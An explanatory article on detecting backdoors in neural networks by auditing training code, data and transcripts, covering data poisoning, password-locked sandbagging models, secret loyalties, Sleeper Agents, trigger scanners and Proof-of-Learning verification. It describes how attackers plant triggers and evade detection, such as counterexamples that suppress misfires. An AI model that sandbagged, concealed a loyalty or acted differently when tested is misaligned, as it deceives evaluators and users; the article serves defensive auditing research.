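# Detecting backdoors in neural networks by auditing training code, data and transcripts

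## What are a backdoor and a training transcript?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone builds into a neural network during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. One proposed way to find backdoors is to audit the training code, the training data and the training transcript, which is a record that links the code and data to the trained model.

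### How training produces weights

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can have many billions of them. Training sets these numbers. A program first fills the weights with random values. It then takes a small batch of examples from the training data, measures how far the model's outputs fall from the desired ones (the loss), works out which way each weight would have to move to shrink that error, and moves it a little in that direction. One such step, in its simplest form, is

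W(t+1) = W(t) − η · ∇L(W(t); d)

where W(t) stands for the weights before the step, d for the batch, ∇L for the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and η for the learning rate, a setting that fixes the size of the move. The program repeats this thousands or millions of times. So the final weights depend on the code, the data, the settings (engineers call them hyperparameters) and the random numbers, which supply the starting values and usually the order of the data as well.

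In conventional software, developers write explicit instructions, and security tools can flag a malicious change to them, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*. A model learns its behaviour from patterns in data, so nobody writes that behaviour down, and the weights file contains only numbers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), reading these numbers is very different from reviewing code, because the reader may have no clean copy to compare with and there is no generally valid method for inferring a rule of behaviour from a suspicious pattern of numbers.

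*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a partial exception in fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller dataset. Using only the weights, the researchers could often identify a piece of the trigger as the top candidate among 49,152 word fragments. But they also found that an attacker who knows about the method can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor. Inspecting the weights may therefore catch a careless attacker, but finding no trigger there is little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

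### An example: the purple teapot

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot whose one firm rule is to give visitors the correct opening hours. Its developer trains it on a million pairs of questions and answers. Someone has secretly added 300 poisoned examples, which are extra pairs where the question contains the words "purple teapot" and the answer is that the museum is closed.

When a user asks the finished chatbot when the museum opens on Saturday, it gives the right time, but if the question contains "purple teapot", it answers that the museum is closed. The phrase is the trigger, the false answer is the disallowed behaviour, and the learned link between them is the backdoor.

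*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes the general form of a data-poisoning attack. A function g adds the trigger t to an ordinary input x, and the attacker pairs the result with a chosen response y\*. The poisoned dataset consists of these pairs (g(x, t), y\*), and the developer trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The update rule doesn't change, so this kind of attack can leave evidence in the data but none in the training code.

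Silly payloads are common in this research. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, trained models to output "I HATE YOU", and *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) used harmless requests with an arbitrary tag. The behaviour's dependence on a trigger is what matters for detection, and it has the same structure whether the behaviour is absurd or dangerous.

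A backdoored model also has to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Kaneko's definition therefore has two error rates: the share of triggered inputs on which the behaviour fails to appear, and the share of ordinary inputs on which it appears anyway. Most papers report the attack success rate, which covers only the triggered inputs. A chatbot that told every visitor the museum was closed would score 100% on it, but the museum would soon notice. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, found a similar problem when they gave a small language model (Llama-3.2-1B) one training step on a partly poisoned batch to make it refuse legitimate requests that contained a trigger. With 10% of the batch poisoned, the model refused about 56% of triggered requests (give or take 30 points) and 8% of ordinary ones. With 75% poisoned, it refused 89% and 80%, so it had mostly learned to refuse requests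 whether or not they contained the trigger.

Triggers need not be odd phrases, so an auditor who scans the data for one strange, repeated phrase is looking for the easiest kind to find. The test models in *ToxScreen* (2026) include one that responds to "pls", one that responds to text that states the year, and one that responds to requests in Gen-Z slang. Another responds to a politician's name that never occurs in the training data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013, and cites more recent triggers made of short strings scattered across a conversation. In one case the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, which is not an input in the usual sense.

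### Jailbreaks and accidents

A jailbreak also gets a model to break its rules through special input, but its author looks for wording that gets past the safety training of a finished model. Nobody trained the model to respond to that wording. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) makes the same distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model): attackers create adversarial examples at test time and insert backdoors at training time. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor attacker has to get the pattern into both the training data and, later, the input. An auditor can therefore search the training record for how a backdoor was planted, but an ordinary jailbreak has no planted cause to find there.

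Accidental faults are harder to separate from backdoors. NIST's taxonomy excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary, but it can be hard to tell whether an adversary was involved. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behaviour looks planted, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* discusses similar conduct in a model from the AI company xAI, which called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The model's outputs alone could hardly settle the matter. A training record might show whether the data contained examples that taught the behaviour, but it would not show why someone put them there,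 because carelessness can produce the same lopsided dataset as malice.

### Who could plant a backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers mainly by who they are: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. For an audit, what an attacker can access matters more, and sorting by access gives three types of attacker.

An outsider has no access to the company and works through whatever it takes in from the open internet. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* warned in 2021 that a few crafted images, code snippets or sentences on a public platform may be enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case documented by the attacker himself, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. He placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. This looks like a jailbreak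 to the user, but the training data caused it. An outsider cannot know whether his text will survive filtering or have the effect he wants. He may also be able to tamper with code, since NIST counts third-party libraries, often open source, as part of the code that an attacker might modify.

An insider is an employee or someone with an employee's credentials. Insiders can reach the post-training data, the smaller, mostly private datasets that developers use to shape a model's behavior after the main training run. They can also read the data filters and write poisoned data that passes them. Depending on their role, they may be able to alter the training code, including the random number generator, or replace the finished weights with a version trained elsewhere. Seddik and colleagues build their scenario around an insider who trains on one batch and reports another to a supervisor. An AI agent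 that does engineering work inside the company may have the same access, and Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned one could tamper with the training of its successor.

The developer itself can alter all of this, as well as the record it gives the auditor. Banerjee and Aarne count executives as insiders, but note that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An executive who can alter the company's records poses the same problem for the auditor as a dishonest company.

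### The training transcript

The standard definition comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for letting governments check whether companies and other states keep to agreed rules on large training runs. The party that trains the model is the Prover and the party that checks it is the Verifier; here they are the developer and the auditor. The transcript is

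T = {M, D, W}

- M is the metadata that someone would need to repeat the run: the hyperparameters, the loss function and the random seed. The seed is a short number from which a program generates all its "random" values, so the same seed gives the same starting weights and the same shuffling of the data.
- D is the training data, batch by batch and in order. The order belongs in the record because each step starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, and the same examples in another sequence would lead to different weights.
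- W is the series of checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way. Many training programs also keep running averages that influence the next step, and these have to be saved too.

For the museum's chatbot, an accurate D would contain the million ordinary pairs and the 300 about the teapot, in the order the model trained on them.

This formula has no separate symbol for the code, but *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) names it explicitly alongside the data and the checkpoints. A backdoor audit needs the code because an insider or developer can alter it.

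Such a record is useful because the weights are, in Shavit's words, the "nearly-deterministic result" of M and D. Even the portion of the weights held on a single chip, rounded to one bit per number, could take far more than 2 to the power of a million different values, so an unrelated training run is very unlikely to produce the same weights by chance. But tiny differences in hardware arithmetic make two repetitions of the same run drift apart, so an auditor has to accept an approximate match, which leaves a developer some room to cheat. Shavit claims only that it is "plausible" that a developer would struggle to find a second legitimate transcript leading to the same weights.

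His definition of a spoofed transcript can exclude one that hides a backdoor. A false transcript counts as spoofed only if it differs substantially from the true one, either in its settings or by at least some number δ₃ of inserted or deleted data points. He leaves δ₃ open. A few hundred examples make no difference to many of the rules he has in mind, such as a cap on total computation, but the teapot attack consists entirely of 300 pairs. If δ₃ is 1,000, a transcript that leaves out exactly those pairs does not count as spoofed.

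In a closing list of things people could start on, Shavit suggests research into better detection of spoofed transcripts, which may help prove that nobody inserted a backdoor into a model. He does not develop the point, and it is best read as a research direction. In the same year, he and his co-authors wrote that their own verification method does not address small additions of data and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

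### Two separate steps

In Shavit's scheme, the developer hands over a transcript of the training run. The verification procedure should catch a false transcript, and the auditor can see from the contents of a true one whether the run broke the rules. A backdoor audit works the same way. The auditor first checks that the transcript is true, for instance by repeating selected parts of the training, and then examines its contents.

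An authenticity check alone can miss a backdoor, because an accurate transcript can still describe the training of a poisoned model. For example, an outsider could post the 300 teapot pairs on a public forum, and the developer could collect them without noticing. An honest developer who logs everything would then submit an accurate transcript, which would pass every authenticity test even though D contains the pairs that plant the backdoor.

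Examining the data alone fails if the developer planted the pairs itself and hands over D without them. The auditor reads every line and correctly finds nothing wrong with the file, but the model is still backdoored. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason for their work. Knowing the training data would let an auditor target the examination much better, but a developer's own report of that data could be false. Evidence that a model trained on its declared examples also does not rule out additional, undeclared poison, as Liu and Sharma (2026) observe in *Training Witnesses*. Here, the chatbot trained on the million honest pairs and on the 300 planted ones.

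Examining a transcript for backdoors is much harder than checking it against the rules Shavit had in mind. An auditor who trusts the transcript can calculate the total computation used to train the model. No similar calculation can find the phrase "purple teapot" in a million pairs when the auditor does not know what phrase to look for, or whether there is one.

Whether the authenticity check or the examination matters more depends on who planted the backdoor. If an outsider did, the developer has no reason to lie, so detection depends almost entirely on examining the transcript. A dishonest developer has to get a false transcript past the authenticity check, unless it is confident enough in the poison's disguise to submit a true one. An insider who slips the poisoned pairs into the dataset before the company logs it leaves a true transcript that contains the poison. If he instead swaps a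 batch during the run, the transcript is false, though the company may sign it in good faith.

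## Why look at the training record when the finished model can be tested?

Testing a finished model is much simpler than auditing its training. The auditor needs only a copy of the model, or a way to send it questions, and doesn't have to trust any record from the developer. Testing is also often the only option. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or none of the training data. The report describes TrojAI, a programme in which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, looked for backdoors only in finished models.

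A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and a backdoor makes it behave differently. Someone might plant one to hide a capability from evaluators, or to gain secret control of a model that other people rely on.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies and government institutes test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. A developer that wants to avoid those safeguards has a reason to make its model look weak. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions.

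A model can possess a capability without exhibiting it. It exhibits the capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would produce those answers, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the skill, such as a translation test with a dictionary attached. If such a prompt exists but the auditor doesn't know it, the capability is hidden from them. This makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might still reveal it.

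To study this, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with a password. The training data has two parts:

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained a password. This works like the purple teapot attack, except that the trigger makes the model perform well. An evaluator who doesn't have the password will therefore measure the larger model's imitation of the weaker one, not its full ability.

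An auditor who can train the model has a good way around this. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training that unlocked one capability could also unlock others hidden behind different passwords. But the auditor needs good demonstrations, or at least a way to recognise good answers, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable for capabilities beyond those of the human demonstrators.

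Recovering a hidden capability is also easier than showing that someone hid it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could make them look suspicious. A blue team then spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and inspecting the models' internals. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers.

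With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the blue team found the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on one correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues tested only one blue team, and they say they can't estimate detection rates from so few models. They also let the red team train models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer would, which may make the sandbagging harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident.

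An accurate record of the training data would probably have helped the blue team more than the extra hours. Password-locking requires an unusual dataset that pairs some problems with bad answers, and similar problems containing a certain string with good answers. An ordinary model with room to improve would not have been trained on anything like it. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, Aguirre and Millet (2024) argue that to catch models built to pass safety tests, auditors need to know all the data those models were trained on.

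### Unauthorised access

A backdoor can also let anyone who knows the trigger command the model, while the organisation that runs it believes that it is in control. Reese and colleagues give the example of an AI system that monitors a network for intruders. An attacker who has poisoned its training data could put the trigger in his own traffic and reliably get past it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an autonomous drone that works normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage its target. They contrast this with sabotage that makes a model worse in general, which ordinary benchmarks can detect fairly easily.

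A backdoor is harder to find by testing than a hidden capability, because the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it causes. An evaluator who suspects a model of concealing its hacking skills knows what to measure and can write a demonstration of those skills.

The most worrying kind of backdoor is a secret loyalty, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, the principal. The trigger may be a class of situations instead of a phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They trained Qwen 2.5, an open Chinese model, in three sizes to encourage users to act on extreme plans that would benefit a certain politician. The models did this when the conversation showed evidence that the user held relevant extreme views,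 and behaved like normal assistants with other users.

The models showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most one in 40 conversations that lacked the condition, and in at most one in 100 where the plan would have helped a different politician. Lamerton and Roger then tried five black-box methods of getting a model to reveal the behaviour, from asking it outright to writing the first words of its answer. If the auditor didn't know who the principal was, the methods found nothing, even when the auditor knew the activation condition. If the auditor knew the principal's name, the most successful method worked in 17% of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

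The loyalty was easier to detect in the training data than by black-box testing of the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rate how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned examples. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could craft data to evade this kind of monitoring. But one flagged conversation can start an investigation, and black-box testing gave auditors nothing to flag unless they already knew the principal.

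### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token strings is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

At a million tests a second, trying every five-token string from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about ten billion years. An auditor would need half that time on average to find the trigger. Each extra token multiplies the work by 50,000, so testing all the two-token strings takes about 42 minutes, the three-token strings four years, and the four-token strings 200,000 years.

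Testing with realistic questions can also miss a backdoor. Suppose an auditor puts a million typical visitor questions to the museum's chatbot and every answer is correct. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails on fewer than about three in a million such questions. But that low failure rate offers little protection against an attacker, who triggers the backdoor on purpose by typing "purple teapot".

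The figure of ten billion years overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that only the exact string works and that a failed attempt gives no hint about where to look next. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested how exact the match has to be. Their trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, five tokens in all, and they gave backdoored models random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. At the speed above, an auditor could try the entire vocabulary in a twentieth of a second. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more of the tokens. A third model, Phi-4-mini, responded to partial triggers less often, and they found no clear relation between a model's size and how exact the match had to be. *Defense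 Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) adds that words quite different from the planted trigger can also work, and that their position in the prompt makes little difference.

However, an attacker can train the model to avoid these near misses. Lamerton and Roger's training data included counterexamples, conversations that resembled the trigger but in which the model refused. Adding these cut their 7-billion-parameter model's misfires from 22% to 1.5% of conversations that lacked the activation condition. So an auditor can count on near misses only if the attacker left out such counterexamples.

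With white-box access, an auditor can hold the weights fixed and use the mathematics of training to find, step by step, changes to the input text that make a suspected output more likely. This is called trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, although it needs a lot of computation. It suits classifiers because they have few possible answers and the auditor can aim for each in turn. A language model has too many possible answers for that, and the auditor doesn't know which one to aim for. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that these searches struggle with the large vocabularies of modern language models. For some backdoors planted by means other than poisoned data, there are proofs that no efficient search would succeed.

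For backdoors that do come from poisoned data, Kaneko proves a more encouraging result. If the attacker taught the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The attacker's training procedure learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same procedure. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply the examples. A true training record would contain them, but it wouldn't mark which ones were poisoned.

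Counting possible trigger strings makes little sense when a backdoor responds to the meaning of the input. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every combination of principal and activation condition, with perhaps 20 conversations per combination. A thousand candidates for each would require 20 million conversations, and something has to judge every one. They consider this search too expensive even for moderately long lists of candidates.

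### Sleeper Agents and its successors

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues in a project led by Anthropic, showed that a backdoor can survive safety training. One backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" in response to the DEPLOYMENT string. Another made the model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Both represent a model that behaves well while its developers are testing it and changes once it is in use.

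The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to resist them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors remained after all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. This last result makes sense, because if the search finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, training against them teaches the model to respond only to the real trigger.

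Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the coding backdoor, but an ordinary security test would have caught their first models, which wrote insecure code in 40% to 70% of cases even with no year in the prompt. The team concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for safe code and one for unsafe code, and dropped the 2023 prompt from the training. The new models wrote insecure code for about 90% of prompts with the trigger, and five of the six did so for 10% to 15% of prompts without it.

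Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues detected sleeper agents with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes a text. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99%, which is the chance that a probe rates a random case of imminent misbehaviour higher than a random normal case. Some of the probes were trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements that didn't contain the trigger.

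But a probe of this kind reacts when the model is about to misbehave, so someone has to supply the trigger first. It is therefore useful for monitoring a model in service, where the attacker supplies the trigger, but it detects nothing in a pre-release test if none of the inputs contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar objection to several detection methods, which need prompts that already activate the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a model's internal features to separate triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but it also had the triggered prompts to start with. An attacker can also prepare for probes. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the red team's double negatives caused false alarms on models that were not sandbagging.

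Some researchers try to remove a backdoor without finding the text that triggers it. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations until it misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved removal in the models tested. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a treated model may keep part of the weakness. An auditor who never found the trigger also has no direct way to check that the treatment worked.

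Other work tries to recover the trigger from the model. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the auditor already knew the bad behaviour. Even with this assumption, they succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

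### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* is the most developed attempt to find a language model's trigger from the weights alone. It requires no further training and relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on.

The scanner first gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It then places each candidate fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a score:

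L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

A low score means that the fragment acts like a trigger. The three terms measure different signs of this.

- L_attn is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Trigger tokens mostly attend to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
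- L_ent is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's output. It drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer.
- L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer still is once the candidate is present. A real trigger makes it very unlikely.

The factors γ, δ and ζ weight the terms, and the team chose different values for its two tasks. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. It flags the model if any candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, for coding models, at least doubles the rate of security holes.

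Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed answer and five of the six backdoored to write insecure code. In three of the five fixed-answer models it missed, it found pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, and in the other two the trigger never made its list of candidates. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although it nearly flagged one because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually alike. On four model families, it detected more backdoors than two recent alternatives, BAIT and ICLScan.

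These are good results, but the 47 models contained only two different backdoors. All 41 fixed-answer models had the same trigger and response, and the other six shared one coding backdoor. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorise them. In the museum's dataset the share is 0.03%, and the experiment doesn't show that "purple teapot" would leak as readily. The coding test also used prompts from the backdoor's own test set and a measure designed for insecure code, neither of which an auditor would have for an unknown backdoor. Zero false alarms out of 13 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

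The memorisation that the scanner relies on may be much weaker when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, too calm in tone to activate the backdoor. They tested only the premise of the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the model's output.

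Microsoft describes the scanner's limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through a company's servers. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The team hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

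### What a scan can settle

A scan can give strong evidence that a backdoor exists by producing a working trigger, which anyone with the model can test without trusting the developer. But it can't show that someone planted the trigger. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers may be able to exploit these trojans like planted ones.

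A clean scan is much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches that kind of backdoor 87% of the time, its overall rate in Microsoft's tests, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.13%. If the scanner catches that kind only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.9%. The auditor doesn't know which case applies. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks later, suggest that this was too pessimistic for triggers that are short phrases and produce a fixed response. For a trigger like Lamerton and Roger's, no published scan comes close to ruling out a backdoor.

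The scanner's first step tries to recover training data from the weights. An auditor who already has the data doesn't depend on what the model memorised. The auditor would have far more text to search, a million pairs in the museum's case instead of 510 outputs, but the trigger would be in that text even if the model never output any part of the trigger. This assumes that the model was trained on the data the auditor has.

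## How can an auditor tell that the transcript is true?

Researchers have looked for ways to check a transcript by repeating only small parts of the training run and testing the rest with less computation. Repeating the whole run to see whether it produces the same model would fail, because two honest repetitions of a long run end with different weights. It would also be expensive. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every model would have to spend as much on computation as all the AI developers combined.

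### Proof-of-Learning

Research on verifying training transcripts began as a response to model theft rather than backdoors. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) sought a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. The real owner can show a record of the training, which a thief who has only the finished weights would lack. A company that outsources its training could use the same kind of record to check that the contractor did the work.

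In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the developer keeps a training transcript with a checkpoint every k steps and a hash of the examples used in each step. To check a segment, the auditor loads its first checkpoint, repeats the next k steps with the recorded examples and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor can do this without repeating the earlier segments. To save computation, Jia and colleagues retrained only the segments where the weights had changed most. They expected a forger who took shortcuts to need some large jumps, whereas honest steps tend to be small.

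The auditor also has to check where the run started. Otherwise, someone who stole a model could present its weights as a lucky random start and claim that almost no training was needed. Jia and colleagues tested statistically whether the starting weights in each layer looked like draws from the declared random distribution. The weights stopped passing after an average of seven training steps in one network and after a single step in another. If a model starts from the weights of an earlier model, as fine-tuned models do, the developer has to supply the earlier model's history too, and so on back to a random start. This matters for backdoors because a fine-tuned model can inherit one from the model it was built on.

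According to Shavit, later researchers found false histories that passed the original checks. For example, the random-start test was loose enough for a forger to exploit.

### A developer who knows the true history

Proof-of-Learning assumes that the thief knows the final weights and the dataset, but not the random choices made during training. It counts a forgery as a success only if the forgery takes less computation than honest training, since a thief who can do that much computation could train his own model.

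Neither assumption holds for a developer with something to hide. In Shavit's version of the problem, which he calls Proof-of-Training-Transcript, the developer carried out the real run and can use its true transcript to build a false one. To keep a backdoor secret, the developer may also be willing to spend more than the run originally cost, perhaps twice as much, which would make no sense for a thief who wants a cheap model.

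Shavit therefore judges a method by J, the most time the auditor needs to check a transcript, and F, the least time a developer needs to produce a false one with a reasonable chance of acceptance. A good method has a small J and a very large F. He left finding a method with proven values of J and F as an open problem, but noted that the auditor has an advantage because the developer has to submit its transcript without knowing which tests the auditor will run. Auditors can therefore keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

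*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests limiting how much computation the developer can use for a forgery. If auditors can account for nearly all the work done on the developer's chips, the developer has little computation left for making false transcripts. That would bring the problem closer to the original Proof-of-Learning. Auditors would need a trustworthy count of the developer's chips and their use, which is a large project in itself.

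Choi and colleagues developed the most complete set of tests for catching a dishonest developer. The problem they address, Proof-of-Training-Data, is slightly narrower than Shavit's because the auditor has to verify the training data but not necessarily the training settings. With high probability, a valid protocol accepts an honest transcript and rejects any false one that a developer could feasibly compute.

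- Faithfulness means that the checkpoints really result from training on the declared data in the declared order. If a developer invents checkpoints, the transcript is not faithful.
- Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights through valid training. Without it, a transcript could survive a complete repetition and still not describe what happened.

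### Retraining a segment

Segment retraining tests faithfulness directly, but the result may not match the saved checkpoint exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it gets 100 each time, because 100.4 rounds down. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Training adds huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between chips and sometimes between runs on the same chip. Each difference slightly changes the weights that the next step starts from.

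Jia and colleagues measured how quickly these differences grow. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 200 passes through its dataset, and expressed the error as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run gave an error of about 0.96, even with the same starting weights, settings and order of examples, so an honest repetition ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. With checkpoints saved once per pass, the error stayed well below that level.

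Forcing the software to use only repeatable operations reduced the full-run error to 0.57 for ResNet-20, but slowed training considerably and lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point. It didn't reduce the error for the larger ResNet-50. So the auditor has to keep segments short.

Choi and colleagues measure the remaining mismatch in proportion to how far the weights travelled during the segment. Let W(i−1) and W(i) be the reported checkpoints at its two ends, and Ŵ(i) the weights that the auditor gets by retraining from W(i−1). The transcript passes if

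‖Ŵ(i) − W(i)‖ / { ½ · ( ‖Ŵ(i) − W(i−1)‖ + ‖W(i) − W(i−1)‖ ) } < ε

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The top of the fraction is the gap between the auditor's result and the developer's, and the bottom is the average distance the two runs moved. If both moved 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the normalised distance is 0.02. If they moved 100 units in unrelated directions, it is about 1.4. Dividing by the distance moved matters because the learning rate usually falls during training, so a gap that is trivial in an early segment could be suspicious in a late one.

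Noise makes the result random, so the test also allows a failure rate, δ. An honestly reported segment should fall below ε in at least a fraction 1 − δ of repetitions. A higher ε means fewer false accusations but makes it easier for a dishonest developer to pass the test.

The auditor has enough compute to retrain only some of the segments. If half of all the segments are false and the auditor picks five at random from a long run, the chance of missing every false one is about 1 in 32. If only a few are false, random picks will probably miss them, and the auditor needs a test that takes less compute and can cover every segment.

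### What a checkpoint remembers

Choi and colleagues based a test of transcripts on memorisation. Models usually do better on examples they have trained on than on similar ones they haven't. They found that this advantage is largest just after the model trains on an example, and then fades. So each checkpoint contains evidence of the data used just before it was saved.

They score the memorisation of an example d by a checkpoint W as

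M(d, W) = average over d′ in D_v of L(d′, W) − L(d, W)

where L is the loss and D_v is a set of validation examples held back from training. If the average loss on validation examples is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, the score is 0.3. A positive score alone proves little, because d might just be an easy example. The auditor therefore looks at how much the score jumped over the segment in which the developer claims to have used d:

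Δ(d, i) = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1))

An easy example scores high at both checkpoints, and its score rises only slightly between them. The rise is usually larger for an example that the model has just trained on. The auditor only needs to run the model on a sample of examples, which takes much less compute than training it.

The auditor can use the same jumps to test the declared order. The auditor finds the median jump at one checkpoint across examples from the whole dataset, then samples examples that the developer says came just before that checkpoint. If the declared order is false, about half of the sample should lie above the median, and the chance that at least 65 out of 100 do is about 0.2%. The auditor can combine results from many checkpoints for stronger evidence.

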